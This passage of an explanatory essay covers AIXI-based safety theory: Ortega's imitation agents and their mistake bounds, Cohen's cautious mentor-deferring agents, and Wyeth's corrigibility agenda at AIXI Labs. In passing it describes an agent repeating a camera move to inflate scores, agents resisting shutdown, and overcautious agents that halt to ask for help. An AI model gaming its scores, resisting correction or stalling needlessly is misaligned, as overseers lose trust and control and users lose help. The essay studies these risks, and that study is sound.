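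### Imitation as a basis for all behaviour

*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) argues that purposeful behaviour in general can come from continuing patterns, without reward as its foundation. Each hypothesis is a single program that generates both actions and observations, and the agent draws its next action from the predictions of a mixture of these programs. Joint AIXI's hypotheses also covered actions and observations, but Ortega's agent never treats its own actions as evidence. If it did, an agent that happened to water the plants would become more confident that watering was right, even though it had observed nothing in the greenhouse to confirm this.

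In Ortega's main theorem, a coin toss decides whether the world completes the next part of a pattern or the agent has to. For example, the grower might list the right treatment for one plant after another but leave random gaps for the agent to fill. The agent doesn't know in advance where the gaps will be, so what it learns from the completed entries also applies to them. Its total expected divergence from what the grower would have written is at most

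ρ/(1 − ρ) × ln(1/w),

where ρ is the probability of a gap and w is the prior weight of the program that describes the world, including the grower. With a 100-bit program and a fair coin, this is about 69 nats. If each gap has one definite answer, the agent therefore makes at most 69 mistakes on average. If nine entries in ten are gaps, the ceiling is about 624.

These bounds are far lower than those for the cautious imitator, but they limit only the number of mistakes, and any one of the 69 could be disastrous. Ortega states that the results are not safety guarantees. The results can also fail if the grower demonstrates only the easy cases, or if the agent can tell when it will have to act. The pattern the agent continues can be any computable rule, including reward maximisation.

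### Too cautious, or no better than the teacher

A perfect copy of a grower who overwaters every August will also overwater every August. Agents that also seek reward can improve on their mentors, but Cohen and colleagues accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit how far the agents surpass people. They hope for "decently-superhuman" performance without catastrophe rather than the best possible performance.

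A cautious agent will also keep finding reasons to stop and ask for help, because simple new events never run out. Cohen and colleagues point out that developers of self-driving cars keep meeting road conditions that their enormous datasets don't contain. A car that stops on a motorway to ask for help may be in more danger than one that makes a sensible guess. The theorems assume that a mentor can always answer in time, which is reasonable when the agent is pruning tomatoes but not in an emergency.

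Actions with a precedent can also be harmful. If the grower once moved the camera to show the plants at their best, moving it is no longer a new event, and an agent pursuing high evening scores may do it again. The guarantees therefore protect better against dramatic new actions that no mentor would take than against small abuses that resemble ordinary work.

### Correctable agents before exact values

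Cole Wyeth would use cautious agents as a step towards learning values. In *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* (2026), he argues that every approach to alignment meets the same obstacle, which is roughly that people need to teach an agent to act on their behalf without the agent corrupting the teaching.

Wyeth is sceptical of aiming directly at people's exact values. Results about AIXI will at best hold approximately for real systems, and he thinks the errors would probably be too large for a precise account of what people value. He would rather start with an agent that does little damage while it repeatedly asks people to clarify its goals, gradually approaching their values. AI safety researchers call an agent that accepts such correction corrigible.

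This seems a sensible order of work, but the theorems so far cover only part of it. An agent that respects precedent has a reason not to be the first to resist being switched off. However, it asks its mentor only which action to take, not whether it has the right goal.

In July 2026, Wyeth, Hutter and Aram Ebtekar announced AIXI Labs, a small non-profit based in London. They plan to prove safety results for variants of AIXI, drawing heavily on Michael Cohen's cautious agents, and to adapt the best ideas to agents built on language models. They also want to strengthen the technical case that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, and to look for flaws in proposed safeguards, including their own. Wyeth has suggested detecting unfamiliar inputs, perhaps with a mixture of expert models, as a practical form of pessimism. This would require the same kind of assurance that Cohen and colleagues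 ask for, namely that the models cover every relevant possibility.

The founders think practical safeguards of this kind will probably work only if superintelligence takes somewhat longer to arrive and alignment turns out to be easy. At the launch, they said they would focus more on experiments from their next round of fellowships. In August, Wyeth posted *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures*, which is about calculating a Bayesian mixture, not how cautious agents behave.
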